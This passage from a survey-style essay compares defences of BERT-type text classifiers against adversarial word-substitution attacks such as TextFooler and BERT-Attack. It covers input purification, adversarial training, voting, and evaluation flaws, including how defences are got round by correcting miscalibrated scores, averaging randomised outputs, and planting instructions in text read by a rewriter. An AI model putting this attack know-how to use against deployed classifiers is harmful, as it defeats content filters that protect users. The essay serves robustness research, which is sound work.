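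They also tried an adaptive attack borrowed from image recognition, which lowered accuracy after repair by 3 to 7 points on AG News. They call this a simple evaluation. The results may contain an error, because one of the Yahoo! figures, 87.6 per cent, is well above the classifier's clean accuracy of 76.5 per cent.

### Changing the text and the decision rule

A defender can also rewrite the text and change how the label is chosen without changing the classifier's weights. MaskPure builds on the mask-and-fill purification that Li and colleagues introduced in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*. It makes 11 copies of each text, hides 30 per cent of the words in each, and fills the gaps. It uses separate models for filling gaps and classifying, rather than one network trained to do both, and fine-tunes only the gap-filling model, on texts like those it will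 have to repair.

*MaskPure* compares three ways of turning the 11 results into an output. The defender can average the probabilities, report each label's share of the votes, or give the winning label a score of 1 and every other label 0. Suppose "negative" wins nine of the 11 votes when an attacker tries "engineered" and seven with "artificial". If the defender reports vote shares, the attacker sees 0.82 and 0.64 and keeps "artificial". With the all-or-nothing rule, the attacker sees 1 both times and cannot tell which word is more harmful.

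The choice greatly affects accuracy under attack on AG News, shown here in per cent. The number in brackets is K, the length of TextFooler's candidate list.

| Output | DeepWordBug | TextFooler (K = 12) | TextFooler (K = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 37.1 | 29.5 | 16.5 |
| Averaged probabilities | 68.9 | 63.9 | 53.5 |
| Share of votes | 79.2 | 76.3 | 69.3 |
| Winner takes all | 87.8 | 85.8 | 84.0 |

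All three versions refill the text in the same way and use the same classifier, so the 30-point difference between averaging and winner-takes-all in the last column comes from the decision rule, not from better repair. The difference also depends on the attack, since DeepWordBug and TextFooler both rely on the classifier's scores. Winner-takes-all might be less effective against an attack designed for services that return only a label.

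*Word Level Robustness Enhancement* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also combines text changes with voting, in a method called "Fight Perturbation with Perturbation" (FPP). FPP first replaces some words with more common candidates, using scores based on how often single words and pairs of neighbouring words occur in the training data. The larger the difference in score, the more likely the replacement. If "artificial" scores 0.7 and "engineered" scores 0.1, FPP replaces "engineered" with "artificial" 60 per cent of the time. It then makes many random substitutions in the resulting text and takes a vote.

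The vote relies on a property that Huang and colleagues call weak robustness: more than two-thirds of random substitutions leave the label correct. A BERT classifier had this property for 97.6 per cent of IMDB reviews, even though a deliberate attack succeeded 87.1 per cent of the time. If P is the share of random substitutions that the classifier labels correctly, the chance that a vote over N copies goes wrong is at most

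exp(−½ × N × (2P − 1)²)

With P at two-thirds, 208 copies are enough to reduce that chance below 1 in 100,000. But the 97.6 per cent describes texts close to ordinary reviews, and the defender samples around the text that arrives, which may have been attacked. The formula applies to an attacked text only if FPP's first step brings it back close to ordinary reviews.

On SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, FPP raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 26.0 to 69.0 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 86.8 to 83.9. This was an easy test, because the experiment allowed only five substitutes per word and the attack and the defence appear to have used the same lists. Retraining is an optional step for classifiers that aren't already weakly robust. The paper's title classifies FPP as robustness enhancement, but FPP's first step is much the same as FGWS, a restoration method.

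### Kinds of method or places in a pipeline

The table sets out what each method changes and whether the defender has to retrain the classifier.

| Method | What it changes | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| TMD | Representation | Not for the repair itself |
| DiffuseDef | Representation, and usually weights | Helpful but optional |
| MC²F | Representation of unusual texts | Not for the repair itself |
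| PuRe | Representation and weights | Yes |
| ADFAR | Flagged texts and weights | Yes |
| RAPID | Flagged texts and weights | Yes |
| MaskPure | Text and decision rule | No |
| FPP | Text and decision rule | Optional |

Five of the eight always change more than one thing, and DiffuseDef usually does. If restoration and enhancement were two kinds of method, most of this table would consist of exceptions. They fit more easily as places in one pipeline:

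label = V(c(R(e(T(x)))))

T changes the text, R changes the representation, training changes the encoder e and the final layer c, and V decides what to return, after several runs if necessary. Restoration is what happens at T, and enhancement is everything after it. A defender can combine several of these steps, and they can strengthen each other, as noise removal and averaging do in DiffuseDef.

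Undoing an attacker's change is also different in kind from making the classifier tolerate it, but this distinction doesn't match the one between changing the text and changing the classifier. TMD tries to undo the change without editing the text. RAPID edits the text but can leave the attacker's word in place.

A defender who rents a classifier can't access e, R or c, but does control what goes into the classifier and what happens to its output. That is enough to use MaskPure and the basic version of FPP, even though both do part of their work after the classifier has read the text. It isn't enough to use TMD, whose approach is closer to restoration.

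## How defences are tested, and how the test can favour one family

Researchers test every kind of defence by attacking it, and the result depends on the attack's settings as well as on the defence. For example, Li and colleagues' 2021 benchmark, *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested FreeLB, an adversarial training method that looks for harmful changes to a text's embeddings. A BERT classifier trained with FreeLB was 29.4 per cent accurate on IMDB reviews under the TextFooler attack. In the 2022 paper by Li and colleagues that introduced mask-and-fill purification, the figure was 7.3 per cent. Both attacks allowed up to 50 candidates per word, but their other limits differed. Some of the gap may come from how the classifier was trained, but BERT with no defence also scored lower in the later paper, at 2.8 per cent compared with 10.3 per cent in the benchmark.

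### Measures and limits

Suppose a researcher tests a classifier on 1,000 texts. It labels 920 correctly, and an attack then overturns 690 of those predictions, leaving 230 correct.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 920 ÷ 1,000 | 92% |
| Accuracy under attack | 230 ÷ 1,000 | 23% |
| Attack success rate | 690 ÷ 920 | 75% |
| 100 minus the attack success rate | 230 ÷ 920 | 25% |

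The attack skips the 80 texts that the classifier already gets wrong, so the success rate is calculated over the remaining 920. Gupta and colleagues report the last measure in the table as "adversarial accuracy", which is easy to confuse with accuracy under attack.

The gap between the two measures is small when clean accuracy is high but grows when a defence lowers it. On MNLI, Gupta and colleagues found that Sample Shielding, which votes over random samples of a text's words, kept 17.5 per cent of its correct predictions under TextFooler, while their own rewriter, ATINTER, kept 16.1 per cent. But clean accuracy was only 41.4 per cent with Sample Shielding, compared with 83.0 per cent with ATINTER. Under attack, Sample Shielding therefore classified 7.2 per cent of all texts correctly, and ATINTER classified nearly twice as many, 13.4 per cent.

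Many papers also report the average number of queries the attacker sent. A higher average means the attack took more work, but it isn't independent evidence of robustness. The search stops when it succeeds, so each failed attack runs the full search and raises the average.

For their benchmark, Li and colleagues set four limits on the attacker:

- The altered text must score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original.
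- Each word has at most 50 candidates.
- The attacker may change at most 30 per cent of the words in an AG News item and 10 per cent in an IMDB review, or about 13 and 20 words.
- The number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words, which is about 2,200 for a news item and 10,400 for a review.

They measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and attacked 1,000 randomly chosen texts. Other researchers use different limits. The mask-and-fill paper set the similarity threshold at 0.7 for IMDB, which may be one reason its attacks did more damage there. Gupta and colleagues set no query limit and say the field has no established protocol.

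Copying scores from one paper to another is therefore risky. The results table in the mask-and-fill paper lists 7.3 per cent for FreeLB, from a new experiment, and 45.3 per cent for FreeLB++, a figure identical to the benchmark's. FreeLB++ appears to improve on FreeLB by 38 points, but the gain was 16 points in the benchmark, where both methods faced the same attack.

### Static and live tests

In a static test, the researcher attacks the undefended classifier, saves the altered texts and then passes them to the defence. In a live test, the attack queries the defended system throughout its search, so every score it receives includes the effect of the defence.

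The earlier example of the negative film review shows why this matters for restoration. The attacker has replaced "contrived" with "engineered" and now needs a substitute for "totally". Suppose the defender's rewriter changes "fully" back to "totally" but leaves "altogether" alone. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Substitute for "totally" | "Negative", classifier alone | "Negative", rewriter and classifier together |
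|---|---|---|
| "fully" | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| "altogether" | 0.63 | 0.63 |

In a static test, the attacker sees only the classifier's scores and picks "fully", which the rewriter later undoes. If the attacker instead sees the scores of the combined system, as in a live test, it picks "altogether", which survives the rewriting. The static attack chooses words without the rewriter in place, so it doesn't select for words the rewriter would miss. It also stops as soon as the label flips, so a small repair may be enough to flip it back.

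A static test would flatter a retrained classifier too, since texts that fool one classifier often fail against another. But researchers who retrain a classifier usually attack the new one directly, as Li and colleagues did in the benchmark. With restoration, the old classifier is still there, and it seems natural to attack it first and clean up the texts afterwards. The bias comes from this habit and not from restoration itself, and some restoration papers avoid it:

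- **TextShelter: static.** Even the *TextShelter* test of transfer between classifiers used finished texts, so no attack ever searched against the repairs.
- **Prompted purification: static.** Moraffah and colleagues collected texts that had already fooled the classifier and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them.
- **Mask-and-fill purification: live.** TextFooler attacked the defended system itself, which is why it altered so many words of the review about oil that Li and colleagues print.
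- **ATINTER: live.** The query counts in Gupta and colleagues' results show this. TextFooler sent an average of 95 queries per SST-2 text to BERT alone and 137 to BERT behind the rewriter. If they had reused finished texts, the two numbers would be the same.

Static tests also make it less clear what a percentage refers to. In the example of 1,000 texts, suppose a defence repairs 552 of the 690 overturned predictions and spoils none of the 230 that survived. A paper could report that the defence repaired 80 per cent of the overturned predictions, that its accuracy on all the texts is 78.2 per cent, or that it correctly labels 85 per cent of the texts the classifier got right before the attack.

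### The length of the candidate list

Li and colleagues tested mask-and-fill purification against TextFooler with 12 candidates per word and with 50. Moraffah and colleagues used the same two settings for prompted purification. The table gives accuracy in per cent for BERT classifiers.

| System | Test | IMDB, K = 12 | IMDB, K = 50 | AG News, K = 12 | AG News, K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 20.4 | 2.8 | 32.8 | 19.4 |
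| Mask-and-fill, full system | Live | 81.5 | 51.0 | 61.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-3.5, prompt with the correct label | Static | 79.3 | 73.5 | 83.6 | 81.3 |

An attacker limited to 12 candidate substitutes per word can use only the word's closest neighbours. Raising the limit to 50 adds substitutes that are further from the original in meaning. On IMDB, this lowers undefended BERT's accuracy under attack from 20.4 per cent to almost zero.

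With the longer candidate list, mask-and-fill purification lost 30.5 points on IMDB and 26.6 on AG News, while prompted purification lost only 5.8 and 2.3. GPT-3.5 may be a better rewriter, and its prompt included the answer. The type of test probably matters too, because in a static test the search ends once BERT alone is fooled, so extra candidates give the attacker no extra attempts against the defence.

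Moraffah and colleagues took the mask-and-fill figures from the earlier paper, so their table compares live results for mask-and-fill with static results for their own method. Their method came second on IMDB at K = 12, even though it had the easier test and the correct label in the prompt.

Researchers disagree about which length is fair. In the benchmark, Li and colleagues found that accuracy on AG News fell as the list grew and levelled off at about 50 candidates, so they chose 50. The mask-and-fill paper argues that lists this long make the text barely readable. If so, some of the attacker's successes shouldn't count. That paper reports results for both lengths, which at least lets readers see how much a defence's score depends on the choice.

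### Query limits and sample size

The benchmark's query limit hardly restricts TextFooler. A greedy attack like this replaces each word at most once, so 50 queries per word are nearly enough for a complete search. The limit mainly affects slower attacks that keep recombining altered texts. These attacks performed poorly under the limit in preliminary experiments, so Li and colleagues left them out.

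A much tighter query limit would help any defence that prolongs the search. On AG News, Gupta and colleagues counted an average of 334 queries against BERT alone and 520 against BERT with ATINTER. If the limit were 400, more of the searches against ATINTER would probably end early, and those texts would count as successfully defended. That could be a fair result for a service that cuts users off after 400 queries, but it would be of little use for judging the defence on a service without that limit.

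Live tests of good defences are slow because the attack searches for longer and the defence runs again for every query. For this reason, Li and colleagues used 1,000 texts for their main mask-and-fill results but only 100 for their other experiments. At around 20 per cent accuracy, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way with 1,000 texts and about 8 points with 100.

Undefended BERT scored 20.4 per cent on IMDB in the main test but 10 per cent in the small test of 100 reviews, although both used TextFooler with K = 12. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the 100 reviews may have been unusually easy to attack, or some other setting may have differed. It is still reasonable to compare two systems within the small test if the difference between them is big, but not to compare a figure from the small test with one from the main test.

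### Whether the altered texts are fair

All these measures assume that the original label still fits the altered text. Human readers don't always agree, as the annotators of TextFooler's film reviews showed, and many altered texts are barely grammatical. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, measured how much attacks depend on such unnatural texts.

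They trained a BERT model to tell altered texts from ordinary ones, first on texts with the kinds of edit an attack makes, but made without any search, and then on finished adversarial texts. They then reran the attacks with the added requirement that the detector give the text a probability below 50 per cent of being adversarial. The table shows attack success rates against BERT on IMDB, in per cent.

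| Attack | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 74.2 | 23.2 |
| TextFooler | 86.6 | 40.4 |
| BERT-Attack | 87.5 | 18.9 |

Undefended BERT had a clean accuracy of 92.4 per cent, so the rule raised its accuracy under TextFooler from about 12 to about 55 per cent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that pretrained language models are more robust than earlier work claimed. Their results support this only if the detector can tell whether a text reads naturally, and there is some reason to doubt that it can. They trained it separately on each attack, so it may have learned patterns typical of that attack rather than what people find odd. When trained to detect TextFooler on SST-2, it flagged 18.9 per cent of ordinary texts. It is also strange that BERT-Attack lost more of its success than TextFooler did, since BERT-Attack picks words to suit their context.

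Unnatural texts can also favour restoration over strengthening the model, because detectors look for out-of-place words and rewriters tend to remove them. A rule like this one leaves the texts with the fewest such words for a restoration method to find or fix. A classifier trained to treat synonyms alike doesn't need to detect odd words, so the rule might favour it. Wang and colleagues report the rule's effect only for undefended classifiers, so this remains a guess.

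Tests can also favour enhancement, by giving the defender the attacker's list of synonyms. SAFER gained from this much as DNE and ASCC did. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, SAFER's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler was 46.6 per cent with the attacker's list and 31.8 per cent with a different one.

### Scores that mislead the attacker

A score-based attack can also fail because the scores no longer help it. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced this effect without improving the classifier at all. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities:

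P(c) = exp(l_c / T) ÷ [exp(l₁ / T) + exp(l₂ / T) + …]

Here l_c is the logit for class c, and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Changing T raises or lowers the classifier's reported confidence but doesn't change the label, because the class with the highest logit always keeps the highest probability.

Suppose the logit for "negative" is 3 higher than the logit for "positive", and a substitution reduces this lead to 2. At T = 1, the probability of "negative" falls from 0.95 to 0.88, and the attacker learns that the substitution helped. At T = 0.1, the leads become 30 and 20, and both probabilities round to exactly 1 in the arithmetic neural networks commonly use. The attacker sees no change and may abandon a useful substitution.

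Raina and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on sentences from the MR film-review dataset. They then corrected the temperature and attacked the model again. The figures are accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent.

| Classifier | Scores as returned | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8 | – |
| The same classifier with a very low temperature | 54.4 | 17.8 |
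| Ordinary training with normalised gradients | 47.2 | 18.8 |
| DDi-AT | 56.5 | 18.4 |
| ASCC with normalised gradients | 54.3 | 15.1 |

The low temperature tripled accuracy under attack without changing the prediction for any given text. The other classifiers became overconfident by accident. Raina and colleagues traced this to the gradient normalisation in DDi-AT, an adversarial training method from image recognition. A developer could easily have reported the 56.5 per cent in good faith.

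To correct the scores, the attacker takes some labelled texts and finds the temperature at which the classifier's probabilities best fit the correct labels. The attack then searches with the rescaled scores, and the researcher tests the finished texts on the original classifier. For very underconfident classifiers, whose probabilities all lie close to 50 per cent, this correction left accuracy under attack at 21.9 per cent. Raina and colleagues had to search for the temperature that made the attack most effective to lower it to 17.8 per cent.

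They assume that the attacker has the logits. An attacker who sees only probabilities can recover what the correction needs by taking logarithms, provided that the service returns enough digits. If the service rounds the probabilities to two decimal places, that information is lost and the attacker has to use a hard-label attack instead. Rounding therefore does hinder the attacker, but any classifier could get the same protection by returning only its label. Raina and colleagues also tested DDi-AT on texts that had fooled the ordinary classifier. Accuracy fell, but not as far as it did after the correction.

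Some gains remain after the correction. Raina and colleagues trained a classifier at a temperature of 200, which pushes the logits of different classes further apart. After correction, its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 26.8 per cent, compared with 18.8 per cent for the same training at the normal temperature. Clean accuracy fell by one point.

Voting hides the scores in a similar way, as seen with the all-or-nothing rule in *MaskPure*. Li and colleagues compared voting with averaging the copies' logits in their benchmark, using the TextFooler attack on AG News.

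| System | Averaged logits | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 19.1 (single copy) | – |
| SAFER | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, hiding 5% of the words | 21.5 | 68.6 |

Hiding one word in 20 barely affects the classifier, and with averaged logits this version of RanMASK was only slightly more accurate than BERT alone. Almost all of its 68.6 per cent accuracy therefore comes from the attacker's lack of usable scores. Li and colleagues recommend averaged logits for showing that a defence works. This matters for both families because *MaskPure* also takes a vote, in its case over repaired texts.

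Randomness has a related effect because it adds noise to every score. Suppose one substitute lowers the probability of the correct label by 0.03 more than another, but the defence adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score. An attacker who tries each substitute once will pick the wrong one about a third of the time. An attacker who tries each 25 times and averages the results will be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. TextFooler tries each substitute once, so it may fail against a randomised defence only because it doesn't repeat its measurements.

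### What an adaptive test has to include

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence to get round it. A live test is not necessarily adaptive. For example, when TextFooler queries a defended system, it searches exactly as it would against any other system.

To test a restoration defence, the attack should query the whole system, including the repair, and favour substitutes that survive the repair, such as common words against FGWS or words that keep their changed meaning through translation against TextShelter. If a detector decides which texts to repair, the attack has to get past the detector and fool the classifier with the same text. If the repair is random, the attack should send each version of the text several times and average the scores.

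A rewriter also gives the attacker a second model to attack. Gupta and colleagues did not test such attacks, and they advise anyone who uses ATINTER to do so. A language model that follows written instructions might also obey instructions planted in the text. Moraffah and colleagues used only the TextFooler attack, which can't plant instructions.

To test enhancement, the researcher should first correct the temperature, as Raina and colleagues recommend for every evaluation, and the attack then has to search against the retrained classifier from the beginning. The attacker should also have substitutes that the developer didn't train on and kinds of change left out of training, such as misspellings for a classifier trained on synonyms. To test voting, the researcher can give the attack the averaged logits or use an attack designed for services that return only a label. A certified system needs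 testing only against changes outside the certificate's stated set.

These additions require more queries. Repeating each measurement 25 times turns a search of 400 queries into one of 10,000, so a query limit that is ample for TextFooler can stop an adaptive attack before it makes progress. The researcher should raise the limit accordingly, or state that the defence has been tested only against attackers with few queries.

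No single attack will find every weakness, so it also makes sense to run several and count a text as defended only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them. Suppose a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 texts correctly, one attack overturns 400 of these predictions and a second overturns 300 others. Accuracy is 52 per cent under the first attack and 62 per cent under the second, but only 22 per cent if an attacker can try both.

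## Which family withstands attacks better

Restoring the input has worked better than strengthening the model in most published comparisons that include both. Its lead ranges from a few percentage points to more than 50, depending largely on which trained or voting defence the researchers compared it with. The lead disappears against some attacks that use a language model to choose substitute words.

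### ATINTER and five rivals

Gupta and colleagues tested their rewriter, ATINTER, alongside five other defences. They used BERT classifiers, attacked every defended system directly and set no limit on queries. The table shows the percentage of initially correct predictions that stayed correct under the TextFooler attack.

| Defence | How it works | SST-2 | MR | AG News | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
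| None | – | 4.8 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial training | Retrains on attacked texts | 5.7 | 11.3 | 19.1 | 2.7 |
| SHIELD | Replaces the last layer with several randomly weighted heads | 6.6 | 12.1 | 20.1 | 2.9 |
| SAFER | Combines predictions over random synonyms | 8.7 | 3.7 | 15.7 | 1.7 |
| Sample Shielding | Votes over random samples of the words | 6.6 | 12.1 | 52.6 | 17.5 |
| ADFAR | Changes flagged texts and retrains | 19.5 | 17.5 | 58.3 | 10.5 |
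| ATINTER | Rewrites the text | 24.0 | 21.1 | 73.0 | 16.1 |

ATINTER came first on three of the four datasets. Sample Shielding beat it on MNLI, but only by severely reducing the classifier's accuracy on ordinary text. ADFAR, which gets most of its protection from changing the words, came second on the other three. Adversarial training and SHIELD, which leave the text unchanged, gained less than two points on every dataset.

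Le and colleagues reported SHIELD's results as relative gains, which would make these figures look much better. SHIELD's gain of 1.8 points is a relative gain of 37.5 per cent on SST-2 (1.8 ÷ 4.8) and 164 per cent on MNLI.

ATINTER's gain ranged from 10.4 points on MR to 54.8 points on AG News. On AG News, even an imperfect rewrite probably leaves the classifier enough clues to identify the topic.

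ATINTER also had an advantage over some of the other defenses, because Gupta and colleagues trained it on TextFooler's output. ADFAR had the same advantage, but SHIELD and SAFER don't learn from attacked texts.

### The choice of training baseline

Gupta and colleagues did not include FreeLB++, a version of adversarial training that searches much further from each word for harmful changes. In the mask-and-fill paper by Li and colleagues, including it makes a very large difference. These are the accuracy percentages on IMDB with the longer candidate lists (K = 50 for TextFooler and 48 for BERT-Attack).

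| System | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| FreeLB | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Adversarial training on word swaps chosen with gradients | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| RanMASK, with RoBERTa | 23.7 | 26.8 |
| FreeLB++ | 45.3 | 39.9 |
| Mask-and-fill purification | 51.0 | 44.5 |

Under TextFooler, restoring the input through purification beats FreeLB by 43.7 points but FreeLB++ by only 5.7 points.

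Even the smaller lead is uncertain, because the FreeLB++ figures appear to come from the 2021 benchmark's milder attack. Compared with undefended BERT in the same test, FreeLB++ gained 35.0 points and purification gained 48.2, so testing both under the same attack might well widen the gap. But the purification system in this table also uses adversarial training, so its score doesn't show the effect of restoration alone.

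The same paper compares purification with ASCC, which trains on blends of synonyms. Under the Genetic attack on IMDB, purification scored 79.0 per cent and ASCC 71.0. However, ASCC's figures are close to those Dong and colleagues had published from tests with a far stronger attack, which cut undefended BERT's score to 16.4 per cent, compared with 45.0 per cent in the mask-and-fill paper. If the ASCC figure came from those earlier tests, the eight-point lead is very weak evidence that purification withstands attacks better.

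A smaller experiment in the mask-and-fill paper compares the two approaches more cleanly, because it varies the repair and the training separately. It measured accuracy under TextFooler (K = 12) on 100 IMDB reviews, where undefended BERT scored 10 per cent.

| Repair | Ordinary classifier | Trained to classify and refill | The same, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refilled copy | 20 | 45 | 63 |
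| Several refilled copies, averaged | 72 | 76 | 86 |

The full training adds 43 points with a single copy but only 14 with several. Averaging likewise adds 52 points to the ordinary classifier and 23 to the adversarially trained one. The two measures evidently protect many of the same texts, so their combined gain is less than the sum of their separate gains, but the best result still requires both. The experiment doesn't include a trained classifier without refilling, so it can't rank the two families.

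### How strong the trained defences are

The benchmark by Li and colleagues is the best guide to what a restoration method has to beat, although it doesn't test any. It tests eleven trained, voting and certified defences under the same limits on the attacker, and no defence has access to the attacker's synonym list. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent, for nine systems built on BERT.

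| Defence | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Data augmentation | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| PGD | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
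| ASCC | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ came first in five of the six columns. RanMASK beat it by almost eight points under BERT-Attack on AG News, but scored less than half as high as FreeLB++ under TextFooler on IMDB. SAFER was never first but varied little, staying between 31.8 and 41.2 per cent. Data augmentation did well only on news data.

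Li and colleagues introduced FreeLB++ in this paper, so the benchmark isn't neutral either. They took the settings for competing methods from the original papers but chose the number of search steps for FreeLB++ separately for each dataset.

ATINTER's results are hard to compare with these. On AG News, undefended BERT had about the same accuracy under TextFooler in both papers, 17.3 per cent in Gupta and colleagues' tests (0.949 × 18.2) and 19.1 in the benchmark. ATINTER raised it to 69.1 per cent (0.947 × 73.0) and FreeLB++ to 51.5, but ATINTER was trained on TextFooler, while FreeLB++ wasn't trained on any attack. Under TextBugger, which was new to both, ATINTER gained about 15 points of accuracy and FreeLB++ 32. This doesn't show that FreeLB++ is better, because the benchmark's version of TextBugger was much stronger and left more room for improvement. But it does suggest that ATINTER's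 wide lead over plain adversarial training and SHIELD is a poor guide to how it would compare with the best trained defence.

### Attacks that the defence has not seen

Defenders can rarely choose the attack they face, so results on unfamiliar attacks matter more than results on the attack used in training. Gupta and colleagues tested every system against four further attacks. The table shows how much each defence changed the share of predictions that survived attack, in percentage points, averaged over the four datasets. It omits Sample Shielding because its low clean accuracy on MNLI distorts the averages.

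| Defence | TextFooler | PWWS | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | +1.0 | +0.6 | −1.9 | −2.3 | −0.5 |
| SHIELD | +1.7 | +0.6 | −3.7 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| SAFER | −1.3 | +0.1 | −6.4 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| ADFAR | +17.8 | +5.8 | −1.3 | +4.5 | −3.0 |
| ATINTER | +24.9 | +11.6 | +9.8 | +8.3 | +1.0 |

Of the five defences, only ATINTER helped, on average, against all five attacks. It helped even against DeepWordBug's misspellings, whereas on SST-2 adversarial training lowered the surviving share under that attack from 18.6 to 10.1 per cent and SHIELD lowered it to 9.7 per cent. Under TextBugger, all five rivals, including Sample Shielding, did worse than no defence on both film-review datasets.

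BAE, which takes its substitutes from BERT, is the exception. On SST-2, ATINTER raised the surviving share only from 33.9 to 34.2 per cent, which could easily be chance. Adversarial training, SAFER and ADFAR all scored slightly higher.

Defences that rely on synonym lists have a similar problem. In the benchmark, DNE, ASCC and SAFER kept only 37 to 46 per cent of their gains under TextFooler on AG News when they did not have the attacker's list. ATINTER's gain on AG News was 54.8 points under TextFooler, 20.7 under PWWS, 16.2 under TextBugger and 10.8 under DeepWordBug, so it kept between 20 and 38 per cent of its TextFooler gain under the other three attacks.

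The tests behind these percentages weren't equally hard. DNE, ASCC and SAFER still faced TextFooler, with many of the same synonyms, while ATINTER faced different attacks, including one based on misspellings. The remaining protection was 9 to 13 points for the three list-based defences and 11 to 21 points for ATINTER. Both families lose more than half their protection when the attack changes, so results on a familiar attack are a poor guide to how either will perform against a new one.

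Defences that aren't trained on finished adversarial texts lose less when the attack changes. Mask-and-fill purification and FreeLB++ are both of this kind. On IMDB, purification gained 48.2 points under TextFooler and 41.3 under BERT-Attack, which also takes its substitutes from BERT, while FreeLB++ gained 35.0 and 34.1. On AG News, though, both lost about half their gain when the attack changed from TextFooler to BERT-Attack, so the size of the loss also depends on the text. News items are much shorter than film reviews and leave less context for repairing a substitute that fits its sentence.

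### Tests on finished adversarial texts

*TextShelter* compares the two families on a wider range of changes, including look-alike characters and texts that mix misspellings with synonyms. The test is static, so its scores can't be compared with those above, but both families faced the same kinds of text.

TextShelter beat adversarial training in all 27 combinations of three datasets, three classifiers and three types of attack, but the margin depended on the type of attack. On AG News, TextShelter averaged 83.7 per cent against character changes, compared with 51.5 per cent for adversarial training. Against mixed changes, the averages were 57.9 and 53.9 per cent. Spelling correction undoes misspellings almost completely, and a retrained classifier has no equivalent.

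Older restoration methods were less successful. On the two film-review datasets, adversarial training beat both Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser and DISP in all six tests with synonym attacks. With an LSTM, a recurrent network, on IMDB, adversarial training scored 53.7 per cent, DISP 38.7 and the recogniser 33.0.

Against DNE the result was close to a draw. The next table gives the gain in accuracy on AG News, in points.

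| Defence | Convolutional network, synonyms | Convolutional network, mixed | BiLSTM, synonyms | BiLSTM, mixed | BERT, synonyms | BERT, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextShelter | 43.8 | 31.7 | 44.4 | 29.0 | 40.2 | 28.9 |
| DNE | 53.8 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 28.8 | 39.5 | 25.6 |
| RanMASK | 39.3 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 26.6 | 14.5 | 13.6 |

DNE led by ten points on synonyms with the convolutional network and trailed slightly everywhere else. Surprisingly, it came close to the other defence on mixed changes, although it trains on synonyms. The static test probably overstated the strength of both defences. With BERT, DNE gained 39.5 points in that test but only 9.6 in the benchmark's live test, where the attacker also used other synonyms.

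### Detecting harmful posts

Hate speech and rumours are a more realistic test than film reviews because people who post them have a reason to evade the filter. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, compared both families on three datasets of this kind. Their main results are for PHEME, for which journalists labelled tweets about news events as rumours or not.

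Each of the four attacks was chosen for a different level of the text. DeepWordBug changes characters, and a variant of TextFooler changes words. TREPAT has a language model rephrase parts of the text, then searches for a combination of edits that fools the classifier. ExplainDrive estimates which features of the text matter most and alters them at several levels.

Chai and colleagues also introduced a defence, LLM-SGA. It uses LLaMA, Meta's open language model, to reword the incoming text several times, classifies the original and all the rewordings, and averages the probabilities. Rewording is a form of input restoration, while averaging changes the decision rule. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, so lower is better.

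| Defence | Classifiers | Success rate of TREPAT | Highest success rate of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | BERT | 43.6 | 75.0 |
| Mask-and-fill | BERT | 43.7 | 73.8 |
| Adversarial training | BERT | 39.7 | 63.4 |
| SAFER | BERT | 45.4 | 61.4 |
| Training that aligns outputs for original and altered texts | BERT | 37.6 | 56.5 |
| Detecting and restoring altered words | BERT | 33.5 | 41.2 |
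| Purification by a prompted language model | BERT | 19.8 | 34.5 |
| LLM-SGA | BERT | 23.3 | 31.9 |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | Five | 23.6 | 27.0 |
| Ensemble that picks the least uncertain prediction | Five | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| LLM-SGA | Five | 15.0 | 19.7 |

When the defender had only one BERT classifier, language-model rewriting did much better than any form of training. This contradicts Chai and colleagues' own literature review, which describes improving the classifier as generally more effective than correcting its input. The difference is clearest under TREPAT, an attack that rephrases whole passages. Training on synonyms or attacked texts barely reduced the attack's success, while prompted purification more than halved it.

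That purification method comes from Moraffah and colleagues, whose main prompt contained the correct label. Its score is meaningful only if Chai and colleagues left the label out of the prompt. But the case for rewriting doesn't depend on that score, because LLM-SGA's prompt contains no label and its worst-case result was slightly better.

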